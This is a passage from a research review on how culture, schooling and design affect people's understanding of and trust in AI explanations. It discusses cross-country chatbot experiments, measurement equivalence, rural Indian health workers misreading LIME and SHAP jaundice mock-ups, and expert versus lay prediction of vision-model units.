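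Dorsa Amir and Chaz Firestone (2025), in *Is Visual Perception WEIRD?*, re-examined this evidence and rejected the theory. Other animals are susceptible to the illusion, it works without straight lines, and people blind from birth experience a version of it by touch. They also found the old cross-cultural data highly inconsistent and criticized later writers for misreporting it. Their paper undermines the best-known example of culture shaping perception, but it doesn't show that culture has no effect on how people see. It also provides little evidence about how people explain behaviour, which depends far more on learning than seeing does.

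In *It's Time to Reimagine Sample Diversity and Retire the WEIRD Dichotomy* (2021), Sakshi Ghai argued that dividing people into WEIRD and non-WEIRD treats most of humanity as one group and hides the diversity within countries. For example, a researcher who adds English-speaking graduates in Delhi to an American study has included a non-WEIRD country but has learned little about farmers in Bihar.

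Researchers often distinguish individualist cultures, where people tend to see themselves as independent of others, from collectivist ones, where people see themselves more as members of a family or group. These labels often fit countries badly. When Daphna Oyserman, Heather Coon and Markus Kemmelmeier combined the available studies in 2002, they found that European Americans were no less collectivist than Japanese or Koreans, and no more individualist than African Americans.

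Even when the label "collectivist" fits a culture, it may not predict behavior. Lavelle gives the example of Chinese and Iranian families, which both count as collectivist because they value harmony. Chinese parents typically maintain harmony by disciplining a disobedient child firmly, while Iranian mothers often stay silent and ignore the misbehavior.

People can also switch between ways of explaining behaviour. In a 2000 experiment, Ying-yi Hong, Michael Morris and colleagues showed students in Hong Kong either American or Chinese cultural symbols, then asked them why a fish was swimming ahead of its group. Students who had seen the Chinese symbols gave more weight to the influence of the other fish. *New evidence finds young people in Mainland China are now bicultural* extends this research to the mainland. If a few pictures can change people's explanations, nationality is a poor guide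 to how someone will explain behaviour on a particular occasion.

### From people to machines

Peters and Carman call an AI explanation internalist if it cites factors inside the model that determined its output, and externalist if it cites things like context, norms or the social situation. Their argument has three steps:

1. Many people outside the West explain behavior by roles, norms and circumstances more than by inner states.
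2. Most AI explanations for lay users are internalist, and they often contain words like "thinks" and "knows".
3. Many people outside the West may therefore find these explanations less satisfactory and less trustworthy.

They offer the argument as a reason to run experiments, and they exempt programmers and other experts, who need to see a model's inner workings to fix it.

They rewrite explanations from published studies to show what an experiment might compare. One comes from Wiski, a learning platform that recommends exercises. The original explanation is "Wiski thinks your current level matches that of this exercise", and the externalist version is "In most Wiski users with your current level, this level matched that exercise".

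The new version drops "thinks" and adds a fact about other users. If Indian students preferred it and American students did not, the reason could be the reference to other people, the missing mental verb or the extra evidence. A cleaner test would change one of these at a time.

Step 1 has reasonable support as a statement about averages, at least for India and the United States, but it covers only part of what the argument needs. The clearest difference in Miller's study was in how often people cited lasting traits. AI explanations rarely include statements like "this model is unreliable", which would be the closest equivalent of "he is irresponsible". LIME might report that "sneeze" counted in favor of a flu diagnosis, which Peters and Carman would class as internalist because it describes how the model weighed its inputs. But a sneeze is a fact about the patient, so someone used to explaining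 behavior by circumstances could easily read it as the circumstance the model responded to.

The argument also assumes that people explain machines roughly as they explain other people. The evidence on physical events suggests that whether this holds depends on what kind of thing people think the machine is. Morris and Peng found a cultural difference in explanations of fish but not of physical events. Nisbett and colleagues report a later study in which Chinese participants referred to surrounding forces more than Americans did when the cause was hard to see, as with floating or magnetism. The two groups explained levers and colliding billiard balls in almost identical ways.

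People may treat a chatbot that talks about its reasons much as they treat a person, and a credit-scoring formula much as they treat a lever. If so, cultural differences should be largest for explanations written in mental terms, like Wiski's, and smallest for a bar chart of feature weights. Opaque models might also resemble magnets more than levers, because the causes of their behaviour are hidden. These are only guesses, since Bender and Beller describe culture's role in causal thinking as poorly understood.

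The explanations people give can also differ from the ones they want to receive. Miller recorded what people said when asked why someone had acted. Lavelle infers from the Chinese newspaper reports that readers needed facts about the situation to be satisfied, but nobody had asked the readers. Research on crime shows why such inferences are risky. In *Not That Important Why You Did It*, Park, Vepachedu and colleagues point out that studies have not found more leniency in cultures where situational explanations are more common, even though one would expect people who blame circumstances for a crime to favor milder punishment. They propose that people in these cultures give less weight to the cause when they judge an offender. If something similar is true of AI, such readers might care less whether an explanation is internalist or externalist, even if they would give externalist ones themselves.

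### Preference and understanding

If the argument is correct and Indian users do find internalist explanations less satisfactory, this would be a result about their preferences or perceived understanding. It would not establish that they understand the system less well, since ratings can differ widely from performance, as they did for the students in Hase and Bansal's study.

People can usually understand kinds of explanation they seldom give. According to Cognition and Culture's *Why reading minds is not like reading words*, there is no evidence of any culture whose healthy adults lack the basic ability to attribute beliefs, intentions and desires to others. An Indian student who reads that Wiski "thinks" an exercise matches her level can presumably predict that she will get harder exercises as she improves, and the externalist version supports the same prediction. The two versions might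 score equally well on a forward simulation test in both countries, even if ratings differed sharply.

Some cultural findings, however, bear more directly on understanding. Nisbett and colleagues describe an experiment in which Chinese and American participants watched pairs of simple figures appear on a screen and judged how strongly the figures on the left went with those on the right. The Americans' predictions depended heavily on the first pairs they had seen, while the Chinese participants' predictions reflected all the pairs. The Chinese participants' confidence also matched the actual strength of the association better. Users who learn how a model behaves by watching its inputs and outputs face a similar task. If the finding holds for AI, showing more examples might help the two groups to different degrees, regardless of how the accompanying explanation is worded.

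Other findings suggest that people's sense of having understood could also differ between cultures. Participants in Korea and the United States read about a kind seminary student who passes a man asking for help while late for a sermon. Without knowing the ending, both groups put the chance that he would help at about 80%. When told that he had not helped, Americans said they would still have estimated about 80%, but Koreans said about 50%. The Koreans had come to see the outcome as more predictable than it was. Most AI explanations also come after the output, so some readers might feel that they could have predicted it when they could not. To detect this, researchers can ask participants in each country they want to compare to predict new outputs as well as rate the explanation.

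## Experiments that compare AI explanations across countries and thinking styles

Peters and Carman also list several other cultural findings that might carry over to AI. In one, Malaysians wanted more detail than Americans did when someone explained an unclear situation, so they might want more detail from an AI system too. Testing such a prediction requires varying both the explanation and the country in the same experiment, which very few researchers have done.

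### A chatbot in Germany and South Korea

In *The Influence of Content and Explainability*, Said, Kang and Potinteu compared how Germans and South Koreans perceived ExplainitAI, a chatbot that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4. The 297 participants formed two quota samples, in which chosen groups, such as age bands, appear in set proportions. The researchers varied only one dimension of explainability, which they call contextual information.

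That choice makes the experiment a fairly direct test of the idea that East Asians attend more to context. If the idea applies to chatbots, added context should improve Koreans' opinions of them more than Germans'.

Korean participants trusted the chatbot more, had better experiences with it and were more inclined to see AI as an opportunity. In the score model, these are population differences, so a designer can't use them to choose which version to offer Korean users. Participants overall trusted the chatbot less on politically disputed topics, such as migration, than on health or entertainment.

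Said and colleagues also report interactions between country, topic and explanation, so the effect of context was apparently not the same everywhere. But their conference abstract gives neither the size nor the direction of these interactions, so it is unclear whether the same version was better in both countries. Migration is also a different political issue in each country, so a chatbot discussing it is not quite the same stimulus in both.

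The sample is small for this purpose. Suppose each participant saw only one of two versions of the chatbot, with equal numbers in each group. To have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction, context would have to help Koreans more than Germans by about 0.65 standard deviations (one standard deviation is the typical spread of people's answers). That is a large difference for a change in wording. If the interaction also depends on the topic, researchers would need even more people to detect it.

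### Explanations that cite goals or beliefs

Other researchers measure how people think instead of inferring it from their nationality. Kopecka, Such and Luck (2024), in *Preferences for AI Explanations Based on Cognitive Style and Socio-Cultural Factors*, studied explanations from belief-desire-intention agents, which are programs that store their beliefs, goals and commitments separately. If a household robot of this kind cooks a meal, it could explain the action with a belief, that it was nearly mealtime, or with a goal, that its owner should eat.

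Participants considered four scenarios involving diabetes, a firefighter, pancakes and shopping. Holistic thinkers tended to prefer goal explanations and analytic thinkers belief explanations. Preferences also varied with gender, religious beliefs, level of education, some fields of study and political party.

This is an interaction with thinking styles in place of countries, though goal explanations could still be more popular in both groups. Kopecka and colleagues also looked for combinations of characteristics that might matter, such as particular pairs of social factors. Some combinations looked significant, but the researchers warned against relying on these results because too few people fell into each combination.

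For a follow-up, *The Role of Perception, Acceptance, and Cognition in the Usefulness of Robot Explanations* (2024), Kopecka and colleagues recruited 512 people in the United Kingdom through Prolific and kept 468 after checks for careless answers. Each participant read descriptions of 28 actions by a household robot. Seven came with a belief explanation, seven with a goal explanation, seven with both, and seven with a sentence that only restated the action. Participants rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how useful it was "in helping you understand the robot's action", so the total for each type could range from 7 to 49.

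The follow-up measured two parts of holistic thinking separately: explaining events by how a person and their surroundings interact, and attending to the whole scene. The last two columns show how the total changed with each extra point on these measures, with other characteristics, such as attitude toward the robot, held constant.

| Explanation | Median total | Interplay as cause | Attention to whole scene |
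|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the action | 20 | −0.84 | +1.09 |
| Goal | 36 | −0.05 | +0.21 |
| Belief | 38 | +0.28 | −0.09 |
| Goal and belief | 42 | +0.64 | −0.12 |

Only the +0.64 is statistically significant. People who see causes as interacting found the combined explanations slightly more useful than other participants did, perhaps because these explanations mention both the robot's aim and its circumstances. But scores differed much more between explanation types than between thinking styles. The combined explanation scored highest, or tied for highest, with 64% of participants.

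The follow-up lends little support to the earlier finding that holistic thinkers prefer goal explanations. Each extra point on the interplay measure moved belief explanations up by 0.33 relative to goal explanations, while each extra point on the attention measure moved them down by 0.30. The two parts of holistic thinking therefore had small effects in opposite directions.

Kopecka and colleagues noticed that people with a better attitude toward the robot rated everything higher, even restatements that explained nothing. To correct for this goodwill, they subtracted each person's total for the restatements from the other three totals. After the correction, people who attend more to the whole scene appeared to find belief explanations significantly less useful, by about 1.2 points for each extra point of attention. Kopecka and colleagues suggest that such people may notice more easily what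 a belief explanation leaves out. However, almost all of the 1.2 points come from higher ratings for the restatements, and ratings of belief explanations hardly changed with attention. Correcting for goodwill is sensible, but it makes every corrected result depend on how people rate the restatements.

### What variation within Britain implies for other countries

Kopecka and colleagues limited the follow-up to the United Kingdom because nationality can affect both thinking style and attitudes to robots. They warn against extending the results to other countries. They planned the study as part of a wider cross-cultural project, but Kopecka's list of publications does not include a comparison between countries.

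The British figures still allow a rough forecast. If Koreans scored a full point higher than Britons on the interplay measure, and that measure had the same relationship to the ratings in Korea, the combined explanations would gain 0.64 points there on a scale that spans 42. Thinking style, at least as this questionnaire measures it, would then hardly change which explanation a designer should choose. However, data from one country cannot confirm that the relationship is the same in Korea.

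Variation within a country also makes it easier to mistake another factor, such as education, for culture. For example, 60% of graduates and 40% of other people might prefer belief explanations in both Britain and Korea. If graduates made up 80% of the British sample and 20% of the Korean sample, 56% of the Britons and 44% of the Koreans would prefer belief explanations. The researchers would find a 12-point gap between the countries even though nationality had no effect. Gender, religion and politics could create gaps in the same way.

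In *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), 52 people in Germany and 60 in China rated possible futures of AI. The Chinese participants were more optimistic, but both groups were convenience samples, made up of people who were easy to reach. The paper also cites a survey in 20 countries in which age, gender and education were the main predictors of people's views of AI.

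Even people in one country can disagree about what makes a good explanation. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* compared six kinds of explanation among US residents and found that how people valued them depended on the person and the circumstances. Averaging over such disagreements can make two countries look alike even when each contains groups with opposite preferences.

### When a design helps in one country and not in another

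Experiments on other features of AI systems show how results might differ between countries. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* varied a chatbot's design in its second experiment, with 400 participants in each of six countries, but did not test explanations.

The paper's first experiment used one chatbot in ten countries. People in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil gave it an average rating of 3.98 out of 5 for being humanlike, compared with 3.29 in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Because the experiment tested only one design, it could show only a difference between populations.

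The second experiment had four versions of the chatbot. The most humanlike version had a name, used emojis and informal language, varied its response speed, and was warm and empathetic. The least humanlike version had a robot emoji, answered at a steady pace and kept to the facts. Across all six countries, the most humanlike version scored 0.39 points higher on the 5-point scale. Within individual countries, the increase was significant in Brazil, Germany and the United States but not in Egypt, India or Japan.

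To show that the design works in some countries and fails in others, researchers need to test the difference between the effects. An effect can just reach significance in one country and just miss it in another even when the two effects are almost equal. With about 100 people per version in each country, the difference has to be about 0.56 standard deviations for researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

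Some effects on trust were opposite in different countries. Participants received 100 points, worth real money, and could send any number of them to the chatbot. The points they sent tripled, and the chatbot decided how many to return. People sent about the same number to the most and least humanlike versions. But on questionnaires, Brazilians reported more trust in humanlike versions, while Japanese participants reported less trust in a version that looked and wrote like a human, though not an especially warm one. The Japanese participants were also less inclined to use that version again or to see it as a friend.

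If this holds up, it is an interaction that changes the ranking, like the one for the third population in the score model. The evidence is suggestive at best. The researchers call the country results exploratory, and six countries, six outcomes and three comparisons with the least humanlike version make 108 estimates. About five of these would be significant by chance if design had no effect on any outcome. The three Japanese results also come from the same people, so they aren't independent confirmations.

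A missing test is easy to overlook when the result is plausible, as a newer experiment shows. *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026) gave Japanese and American participants AI-written drafts and measured how much of each draft they kept. Some drafts used a high-context style, which leaves more for the reader to infer, and others used a more direct, low-context style. The researchers expected the high-context drafts to suit the Japanese participants.

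| Share of the draft kept | High-context draft | Low-context draft | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 0.904 | 0.869 | +0.035 |
| Americans | 0.937 | 0.945 | −0.008 |

Americans kept more of both drafts, which is a population difference. The differences in the last column have opposite signs, as one would expect if each group preferred its own style. But the researchers tested each group separately, and the American difference was not significant (p = 0.689). They point out that Americans kept so much of every draft that there was little room for a preference to show. The Japanese result is solid, but the evidence for an interaction is the 0.043 gap between the two differences, which the researchers did not test.

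### Whether a rating means the same thing everywhere

Most of these results are ratings, and people in different countries may use the same scale differently. Some avoid the ends of a scale out of modesty, and others tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire proposes. A simple formula shows which comparisons this spoils. Let *p* stand for the population again:

rating = *a*(*p*) + *b*(*p*) × opinion

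Here *a* is a group's tendency to give high or low ratings regardless of its opinion, and *b* is how much its ratings change when its opinion changes. If *a* differs between Germany and Korea, Koreans can appear to trust a chatbot more than Germans do even when both trust it equally. The same problem could explain any difference in ratings between populations, including the one for ExplainitAI.

Comparing two explanations within each country removes *a*, which raises or lowers both ratings equally, but it doesn't remove *b*. Suppose people in both countries consider explanation A better than B by the same amount, but *b* is 1 in one country and 0.5 in the other. A's lead in the ratings will be twice as large in the first country, and the researchers will find an interaction that comes only from how people use the scale. As long as *b* is positive, it can't reverse the ranking, so a reversal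 is much better evidence of a real interaction.

Psychologists say that a questionnaire has measurement equivalence if people with the same opinion give the same answers whatever their group or language. It has several levels:

- Configural equivalence means that the same questions belong together in each language. If one translation of "trust" is closer to "rely on" and another is closer to "have faith in", people are answering different questions, and even a reversed ranking may be an accident of wording.
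- Metric equivalence means that *b* is also the same, so researchers can compare the size of an explanation's effect between countries.
- Scalar equivalence means that *a* is the same as well, so they can compare average ratings.

Researchers can test all three if they ask several questions about the same thing. They fit a statistical model in which one hidden opinion drives all the answers, then check whether each question has the same *a* and *b* in every language. They can't run this check on the main outcome of the humanlike design experiments, because it was a single question about how humanlike the chatbot was, which participants answered in their own languages. Kopecka's two measures of holistic thinking each had three questions, taken from a short scale that its developers had validated in Spain and the United States. Researchers would have to check the scale in Britain and Korea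 before using it to compare them.

Behavior can be easier to compare than opinions, but it has scale problems too. The humanlike design study measured engagement partly by the length of people's messages. The same content takes different numbers of words or word pieces in different languages, so the researchers rescaled the lengths within each country, with 0 for the tersest participant and 1 for the wordiest. This rescaling works like a change in *b*. If message lengths range over 100 units in one country and 200 in another, a design that adds 10 units in both will have an effect of 0.10 in the first and 0.05 in the second.

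Sometimes the test material has no equivalent in another language. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) examined how far people rely on an AI answer when its wording sounds more or less certain. People relied on confident wording about 65% of the time on average, and heavily in every language tested. This part of the study left out Mandarin because the models rarely produced weakly confident phrases in it, so the three levels of confidence could not be compared with those in other languages. An experiment on explanations in Mandarin and English could have the same problem if the explanations include statements of confidence.

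Differences in experience with AI may also be mistaken for cultural differences. If Korean participants had used chatbots more than German ones, that might explain some of their trust. Researchers can record experience and adjust for it, but the same adjustment may not suit every country. In Tampere University's twelve-country survey, good experiences with AI were associated with trust in every country, but the link between trust and people's confidence in their own ability to use AI varied. Experience may also matter for some outcomes and not others. In the ten-country study of humanlike chatbots, people who had used AI more did not differ significantly from others in how humanlike they found the chatbot.

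Quality checks can also make samples less comparable. In the second humanlike design experiment, the researchers kept 2,400 participants and excluded 1,212 others, most of them for failing an attention check. If people in some countries failed more often, because of a clumsy translation or different survey-answering habits, the remaining participants from those countries would be a more selected group.

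### Testing understanding instead of trust

A forward simulation test avoids the problem of rating habits, because a prediction is right or wrong no matter how modest the participant is. Translation and experience would still affect the results. The country comparisons above measured trust, preference or use, and no published experiment seems to compare measured understanding of AI explanations across countries.

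In *The Role of Cognitive Styles for Explainable AI*, Riefle, Hemmer and colleagues (2024) tested how rational and intuitive thinking affect people's understanding of an AI model with different types of explanation, using a single sample of 210 people. They conclude that designers should tailor explanations to people's thinking styles. That advice makes sense only if the best type of explanation depends on a person's thinking style. But rational and intuitive thinking are not the same as analytic and holistic thinking, so the result can't be applied to differences between East Asia and the West.

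WUN's *Calibrating Trust Through Explainable AI* (2026) describes a planned experiment by universities in New Zealand, Canada, Indonesia and the Netherlands. Participants in all four regions will ask ChatGPT about health, education and mental health. Half will use a standard version, and half will use a version whose answers include a confidence level and an explanation. Because every region will use the same two versions, the researchers can test directly whether explanations help more in some places than in others.

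The researchers intend to measure understanding with questionnaires, so their results will be about perceived understanding. Their stated aim is calibrated trust, meaning that people trust the system when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong. A questionnaire about general trust can't show whether trust is calibrated. The researchers would need to know which of the chatbot's answers were wrong and whether participants in each region doubted those answers in particular.

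## Community health workers in rural India reading LIME and SHAP

Okolo, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) wanted to find out what people see when they look at an explanation, which a questionnaire can't show. In *If it is easy to understand, then it will have value*, they asked 35 community health workers in rural Uttar Pradesh, one of India's poorest states, to think aloud while looking at simplified LIME and SHAP pictures, and all of them struggled.

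Community health workers are usually local women who visit families at home and provide basic care after a few weeks of training. Thirteen of these 35 workers had finished middle school, 15 had finished high school and seven had a university degree. They had done the job for 14 years on average. None used a computer, and most had never heard of AI.

### A mock app for jaundice

Jaundice turns a newborn's skin yellow as a pigment called bilirubin builds up in the blood. Each participant photographed a yellow doll with an iPad app, which then displayed a diagnosis, such as moderate or severe jaundice, and two pictures explaining it. The app contained no AI, and Okolo and colleagues had chosen each diagnosis in advance and designed the pictures.

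They chose which areas to highlight using Kramer's rule, a chart for judging jaundice by eye. The yellowing starts at the head and reaches the palms and soles last. They therefore highlighted the hands and feet for a diagnosis of severe jaundice, and the shoulders, arms, torso and legs for a moderate one.

The LIME screen showed the original photograph and a highlighted copy. The SHAP screen showed the photograph and three copies, one each for mild, moderate and severe jaundice, covered with small colored boxes and arranged in order of the app's supposed confidence. Native speakers on the team translated the text into Hindi.

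LIME normally uses green for areas that count toward the output and red for areas that count against it. Staff at the local organization that recruited the participants worried about the red, because public health messages often use it for danger. A healthy part of the body might look like the sickest part. So the researchers changed LIME's green to yellow and its red to gray. In SHAP, where red normally marks areas that count toward the output, they used yellow for those areas and green for areas that count against it. The yellow may have caused a new problem, since it is also the color of jaundice.

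### Sick body parts or reasons for the diagnosis

Okolo and colleagues meant the highlights to mark the parts of the photograph that had led to the diagnosis, but the participants thought the highlights marked the parts of the baby that had jaundice. One participant thought the yellow boxes in the SHAP picture marked infected areas and the green boxes marked healthy ones.

When the interviewers asked another participant why the baby's foot was not yellow, she answered that the foot had less jaundice than the rest of the body. According to the researchers, the real reason was that yellow feet are a sign of severe jaundice, so their absence pointed the model toward "moderate". But if the foot helped settle the diagnosis, a real explanation might well have highlighted it, and the mock explanation did not. Since the researchers had based the highlights on a chart of visible signs, the participant's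 answer arguably described the picture better than theirs did.

The two interpretations differ more clearly in severe cases. A baby with severe jaundice is yellow all over, yet the picture for "severe" highlighted mainly the hands and feet. Some participants noticed that the copy labeled "moderate" had more yellow boxes than the one labeled "severe", and suggested that either the labels or their own understanding must be wrong. They had found a problem with the idea that yellow boxes mean disease. All the participants knew that jaundice affects the whole body, but when discussing the pictures, they talked as if some parts had more of it than others.

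This misunderstanding matters most when a model has learned the wrong thing. Suppose a real jaundice model had learned to diagnose jaundice from the yellow blankets that one hospital uses for sick babies. An accurate explanation would highlight the blanket. Someone who understands highlights as the model's reasons can work out that a healthy baby on the same blanket would also be diagnosed with jaundice, while someone who reads them as symptoms would probably be puzzled. The mock app had no such flaw, so the study doesn't show whether the health workers would have noticed one.

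### Stories, temperatures and certainty

The row of SHAP pictures confused people in other ways. One participant thought it showed a single baby over time, whose moderate jaundice improved to mild with medicine and then relapsed into severe jaundice. Others thought it showed several different babies.

The researchers tried to make the app's confidence clearer by adding percentages. One participant took the 95 on one picture for a body temperature in Fahrenheit, then could not make sense of the 3 and the 2 on the other two. When the researchers made the less likely pictures smaller instead, several participants thought the pictures showed children of different ages.

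Only one of the 35 participants made good use of the color bar that served as a key. Its Hindi labels included words for "less" and "more", which one participant took to mean less blood and more yellowness. Many read −0.000010 on the SHAP scale as 10. Reading the number correctly would not have helped them, because the researchers had copied the scale from an example in SHAP's documentation.

The health workers also tended to treat the diagnosis as a fact. They compared the app to a thermometer or a blood pressure monitor, and one said that a machine can never be wrong. When a picture contradicted what they knew about jaundice, they doubted themselves instead of the app. The Hindi wording led one participant to the opposite view. The closest Hindi word for "predicted" also means "prophecy", so she thought the app's diagnosis was uncertain and a doctor would give the real one, which is a fairly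 sensible way to treat an AI screening tool.

### Why they still wanted explanations

Despite their confusion, the participants strongly supported including explanations in the app. They hoped to learn more about diagnosing jaundice and to show families that the diagnosis was not arbitrary. One added that the explanations should stay only if people like her could understand them.

Okolo and colleagues also report that the explanations strengthened participants' already high trust in the app. This evidence is limited because everyone saw the explanations, so nobody knows how much a similar group would have trusted the app without them. A staff member of the organization that recruited the participants and rewarded them for taking part also sat in on the interviews, which may have made it awkward for some participants to criticize the app.

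The health workers wanted the app to name the symptoms behind its diagnosis. That might serve them better than a map of important pixels, since their job is to recognize illness and explain it to parents. But a list of symptoms is faithful only if the model uses those symptoms, so it would be plausible but false for the model that relies on blankets.

### Changing the pictures

The researchers redesigned the pictures as the interviews went on. They first replaced the yellow in LIME with dark and light pink, but participants assumed that dark pink meant more severe jaundice. The yellow therefore can't be the only cause of the main misunderstanding.

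Next they removed the colors. In LIME, they circled the important parts and added a sentence saying that these had contributed more to the prediction. In SHAP, circles stood for a larger contribution and squares for a smaller one. One participant then explained correctly that the circled parts played a larger role in telling the computer about the jaundice. With SHAP, participants needed some coaching to reach a similar understanding.

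Okolo and colleagues write in their discussion that removing color "drastically improved" understanding, but in their results, only a few participants benefited and most still took the circled parts for symptoms. They don't report how many people saw each version. The colorless LIME version also had clearer text and omitted the original photograph, so any improvement could have come from those changes.

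No redesigned explanation seems to have outperformed LIME or SHAP in a controlled test with users like these health workers. In *Better Together?* (2024), 43 people without AI expertise used modular, question-based explanations to decide whether to deploy a public AI system. The study compared people working alone with people working in groups, not one kind of explanation with another.

### Culture, schooling or poor design

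The study is good evidence against the claim that people in general can understand simplified LIME and SHAP pictures. But it covers a single population and has no scores, so it can't show whether these health workers would rank explanation methods differently from anyone else. It also can't show why they struggled.

*Towards a Praxis for Intercultural Ethics in Explainable AI* (Okolo, 2023) treats technical knowledge and cultural differences as separate barriers to understanding an explanation. The health workers in Uttar Pradesh faced both at once. Limited schooling probably doesn't fully explain their difficulty, because the seven university graduates among them struggled too. But the paper doesn't say what the graduates had studied, and like the other workers, they had no experience with computers.

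Poor design is at least as plausible a cause. The pictures used yellow highlights for jaundice, which turns skin yellow. Their labels didn't make clear what there was more or less of, and the numbers on their scale were meaningless. The researchers acknowledge they can't tell whether the problem was their drawings, the complexity of jaundice, or LIME and SHAP themselves.

Bad explanations are also common elsewhere. In *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (2025), developers wrote explanations of a medical AI system for its end users. The researchers judged 88% of these explanations likely to be incomprehensible without machine learning expertise. Developers used terms like "kappa" and "confusion matrix" where medical staff would expect "sensitivity". Nobody tested the explanations on the intended readers, so the 88% is an expert guess about what those readers would understand.

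Researchers could separate the causes by showing the same pictures to Indian computer science students and to home-care aides in Germany who left school at 16. If the aides also saw symptoms and the students did not, technical training would be a better explanation than nationality. Researchers could also ask all three groups to predict what the app would say about a healthy baby on a yellow blanket, which would measure their understanding without relying on an interviewer's judgement.

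### Other people who read heat maps as maps of disease

No published study seems to have tried the jaundice pictures on lay people in the West, but some of the same mistakes have turned up there, of which overreliance on AI is the best documented. Okolo and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, one of several with mainly American crowdworkers, as evidence that people accept an AI's wrong decisions without checking them. This can lead to the same errors as believing that a machine can never be wrong, though the two aren't quite the same.

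A review of research on heat maps, *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), found that people tend to infer that an AI is correct when the map highlights informative parts of an image. They also misinterpret how relevant the highlighted features are. The review also describes a study in which heat maps misled medical experts into seeing disease in normal images.

Some radiologists seem to judge heat maps partly by how well the maps mark disease, much as the health workers did. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven radiologists assessed heat maps for an AI model that diagnoses a muscle disease. They praised maps that helped them recognize the diseased area, and one called a map unreliable, explaining, "I disagree with what the AI is highlighting".

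*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) scored eight heat-map methods partly on how well they located collapsed lungs and pneumonia in X-rays. That is a reasonable test if doctors will use the maps to find disease, but a map could fail it and still describe the model faithfully. The paper also tested faithfulness more directly by randomizing the model's weights, as Heap and colleagues did. Five of the eight methods failed this second test on the collapsed-lung images, and two failed it on the pneumonia images, because their maps hardly changed.

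The confusion is understandable, since a medical model that works well will mostly rely on signs of disease. A person who assumes the highlights are symptoms will usually be right and have little reason to learn that the two differ.

Most of the health workers' ideas about color are also common outside India. They associated green with safety, yellow with warning and red with danger, as at traffic lights. They associated gray and blue with a lack of blood, which may be more specific to their work. Designers of explanations share no color code that users could learn instead. Red marks what counts against the output in LIME and what counts toward it in SHAP. Partnership on AI's *Studying AI Explanations to Improve Healthcare for Underserved Communities* includes a mock-up for technicians who record heart signals, in which red marks the most important area and purple the least.

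Anyone who reads comics might also see a story in the row of SHAP pictures, but nobody seems to have tested this.

### Later fieldwork in Rajasthan

More recent studies in India have used chatbots instead of pictures. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain, 2025) describes a study in which 61 ASHAs, India's government-supported community health workers, compared four mock chatbots that framed the same health advice differently. One was neutral, one cited what most local ASHAs do, one told them about a particular colleague, and one spoke for the health department. The ASHAs then said whether they would follow specific advice, about half of which was wrong.

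The table combines routine and difficult questions, using counts worked out from the published percentages.

| Voice | Times preferred, out of 61 | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 22 | 21 of 25 (84%) | 18 of 33 (55%) |
| Most local ASHAs | 36 | 23 of 29 (79%) | 20 of 29 (69%) |
| One colleague | 53 | 24 of 28 (86%) | 34 of 36 (94%) |
| Health department | 11 | 35 of 39 (90%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

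The most popular voice helped ASHAs least in rejecting bad advice, and the least popular helped them most. A designer who relied on preferences would have chosen the most dangerous version. Hase and Bansal found a similar mismatch among undergraduates, so it isn't unique to India.

Wadhwa and colleagues attribute the difference to tone, and one ASHA said that the official style made her slow down and compare the advice with what she knew. But the wording also changed what the chatbot claimed. ASHAs learn the health department's guidelines in training, so they can recognize a false statement about them, but they can't easily check a story about a colleague who stopped counseling a reluctant family, which could be true.

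Education, age and experience had no significant effect on whether ASHAs followed the advice. Schooling may still matter, since only eight of the 61 had a middle-school education or less and 11 had a degree. The study also tested the wording of a chatbot's advice, not explanations of how a model works.

Similar tools are already in use. In *ASHABot*, Ramjee, Chhokar and colleagues (2025) deployed a WhatsApp chatbot that ASHAs used to ask questions privately. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026) let 20 ASHAs try a chatbot for practicing difficult conversations about family planning. Several wanted to play its audio to the families they visit, although its designers meant it only for training. The health workers in Uttar Pradesh had similar plans for the jaundice explanations. In both cases, an explanation that works for the health worker might still mislead the family.

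Even less is known about patients who get an AI diagnosis with no health worker to interpret it. Brown and Yamoah (2026), in *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, found no systematic research on how patients in sub-Saharan Africa understand such diagnoses. Tuberculosis programs in Tanzania already use software to read chest X-rays where radiologists are scarce. Brown and Yamoah report that nobody tells the patients that AI has analyzed their X-rays.

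## Lay people and experts predicting what activates a vision model's units

The health workers in Uttar Pradesh had no technical training, which may be one reason they misread the heat maps. In the picture test by Borowski and colleagues, however, lay people and experts were about equally good at predicting what would activate an image-recognition network. The researchers later cited this result when they moved their experiments to a crowdwork platform.

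### Ten experts and thirteen lay people

The test compares two ways of showing people what a unit of the network responds to. Natural reference images are photographs that strongly activate the unit, taken from ImageNet, a large labeled collection. Synthetic reference images come from feature visualization, in which a program starts with random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step to make the unit respond more strongly.

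The well-known results, 82% correct choices with synthetic images and 92% with natural ones, come from a first experiment whose 10 participants were all experts. The 13 lay participants took part only in the second experiment, alongside 10 experts. Experts were people who knew or had worked with convolutional neural networks, the type of network in the test, and most of them also knew feature visualization.

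The second experiment varied how many reference images participants saw. With nine strongly and nine weakly activating images, as in the first experiment, participants scored 72% with synthetic images and 91% with natural ones. With a single strongly activating image, they scored 65% and 73%. Experts and lay people did not differ significantly in accuracy (p = .44), which the researchers had not expected. They concluded that future studies might use larger groups of lay people instead of selected experts.

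### Why a non-significant difference is not equality

If experts and lay people were equally good, chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one 44% of the time, so the experiment provides no real evidence of a difference. But a real difference can go undetected when a sample is small or people's scores vary a lot. In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, Altman and Bland (1995) warn against treating a result like this as evidence that no difference exists. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, still count this mistake among the most widespread in the scientific literature.

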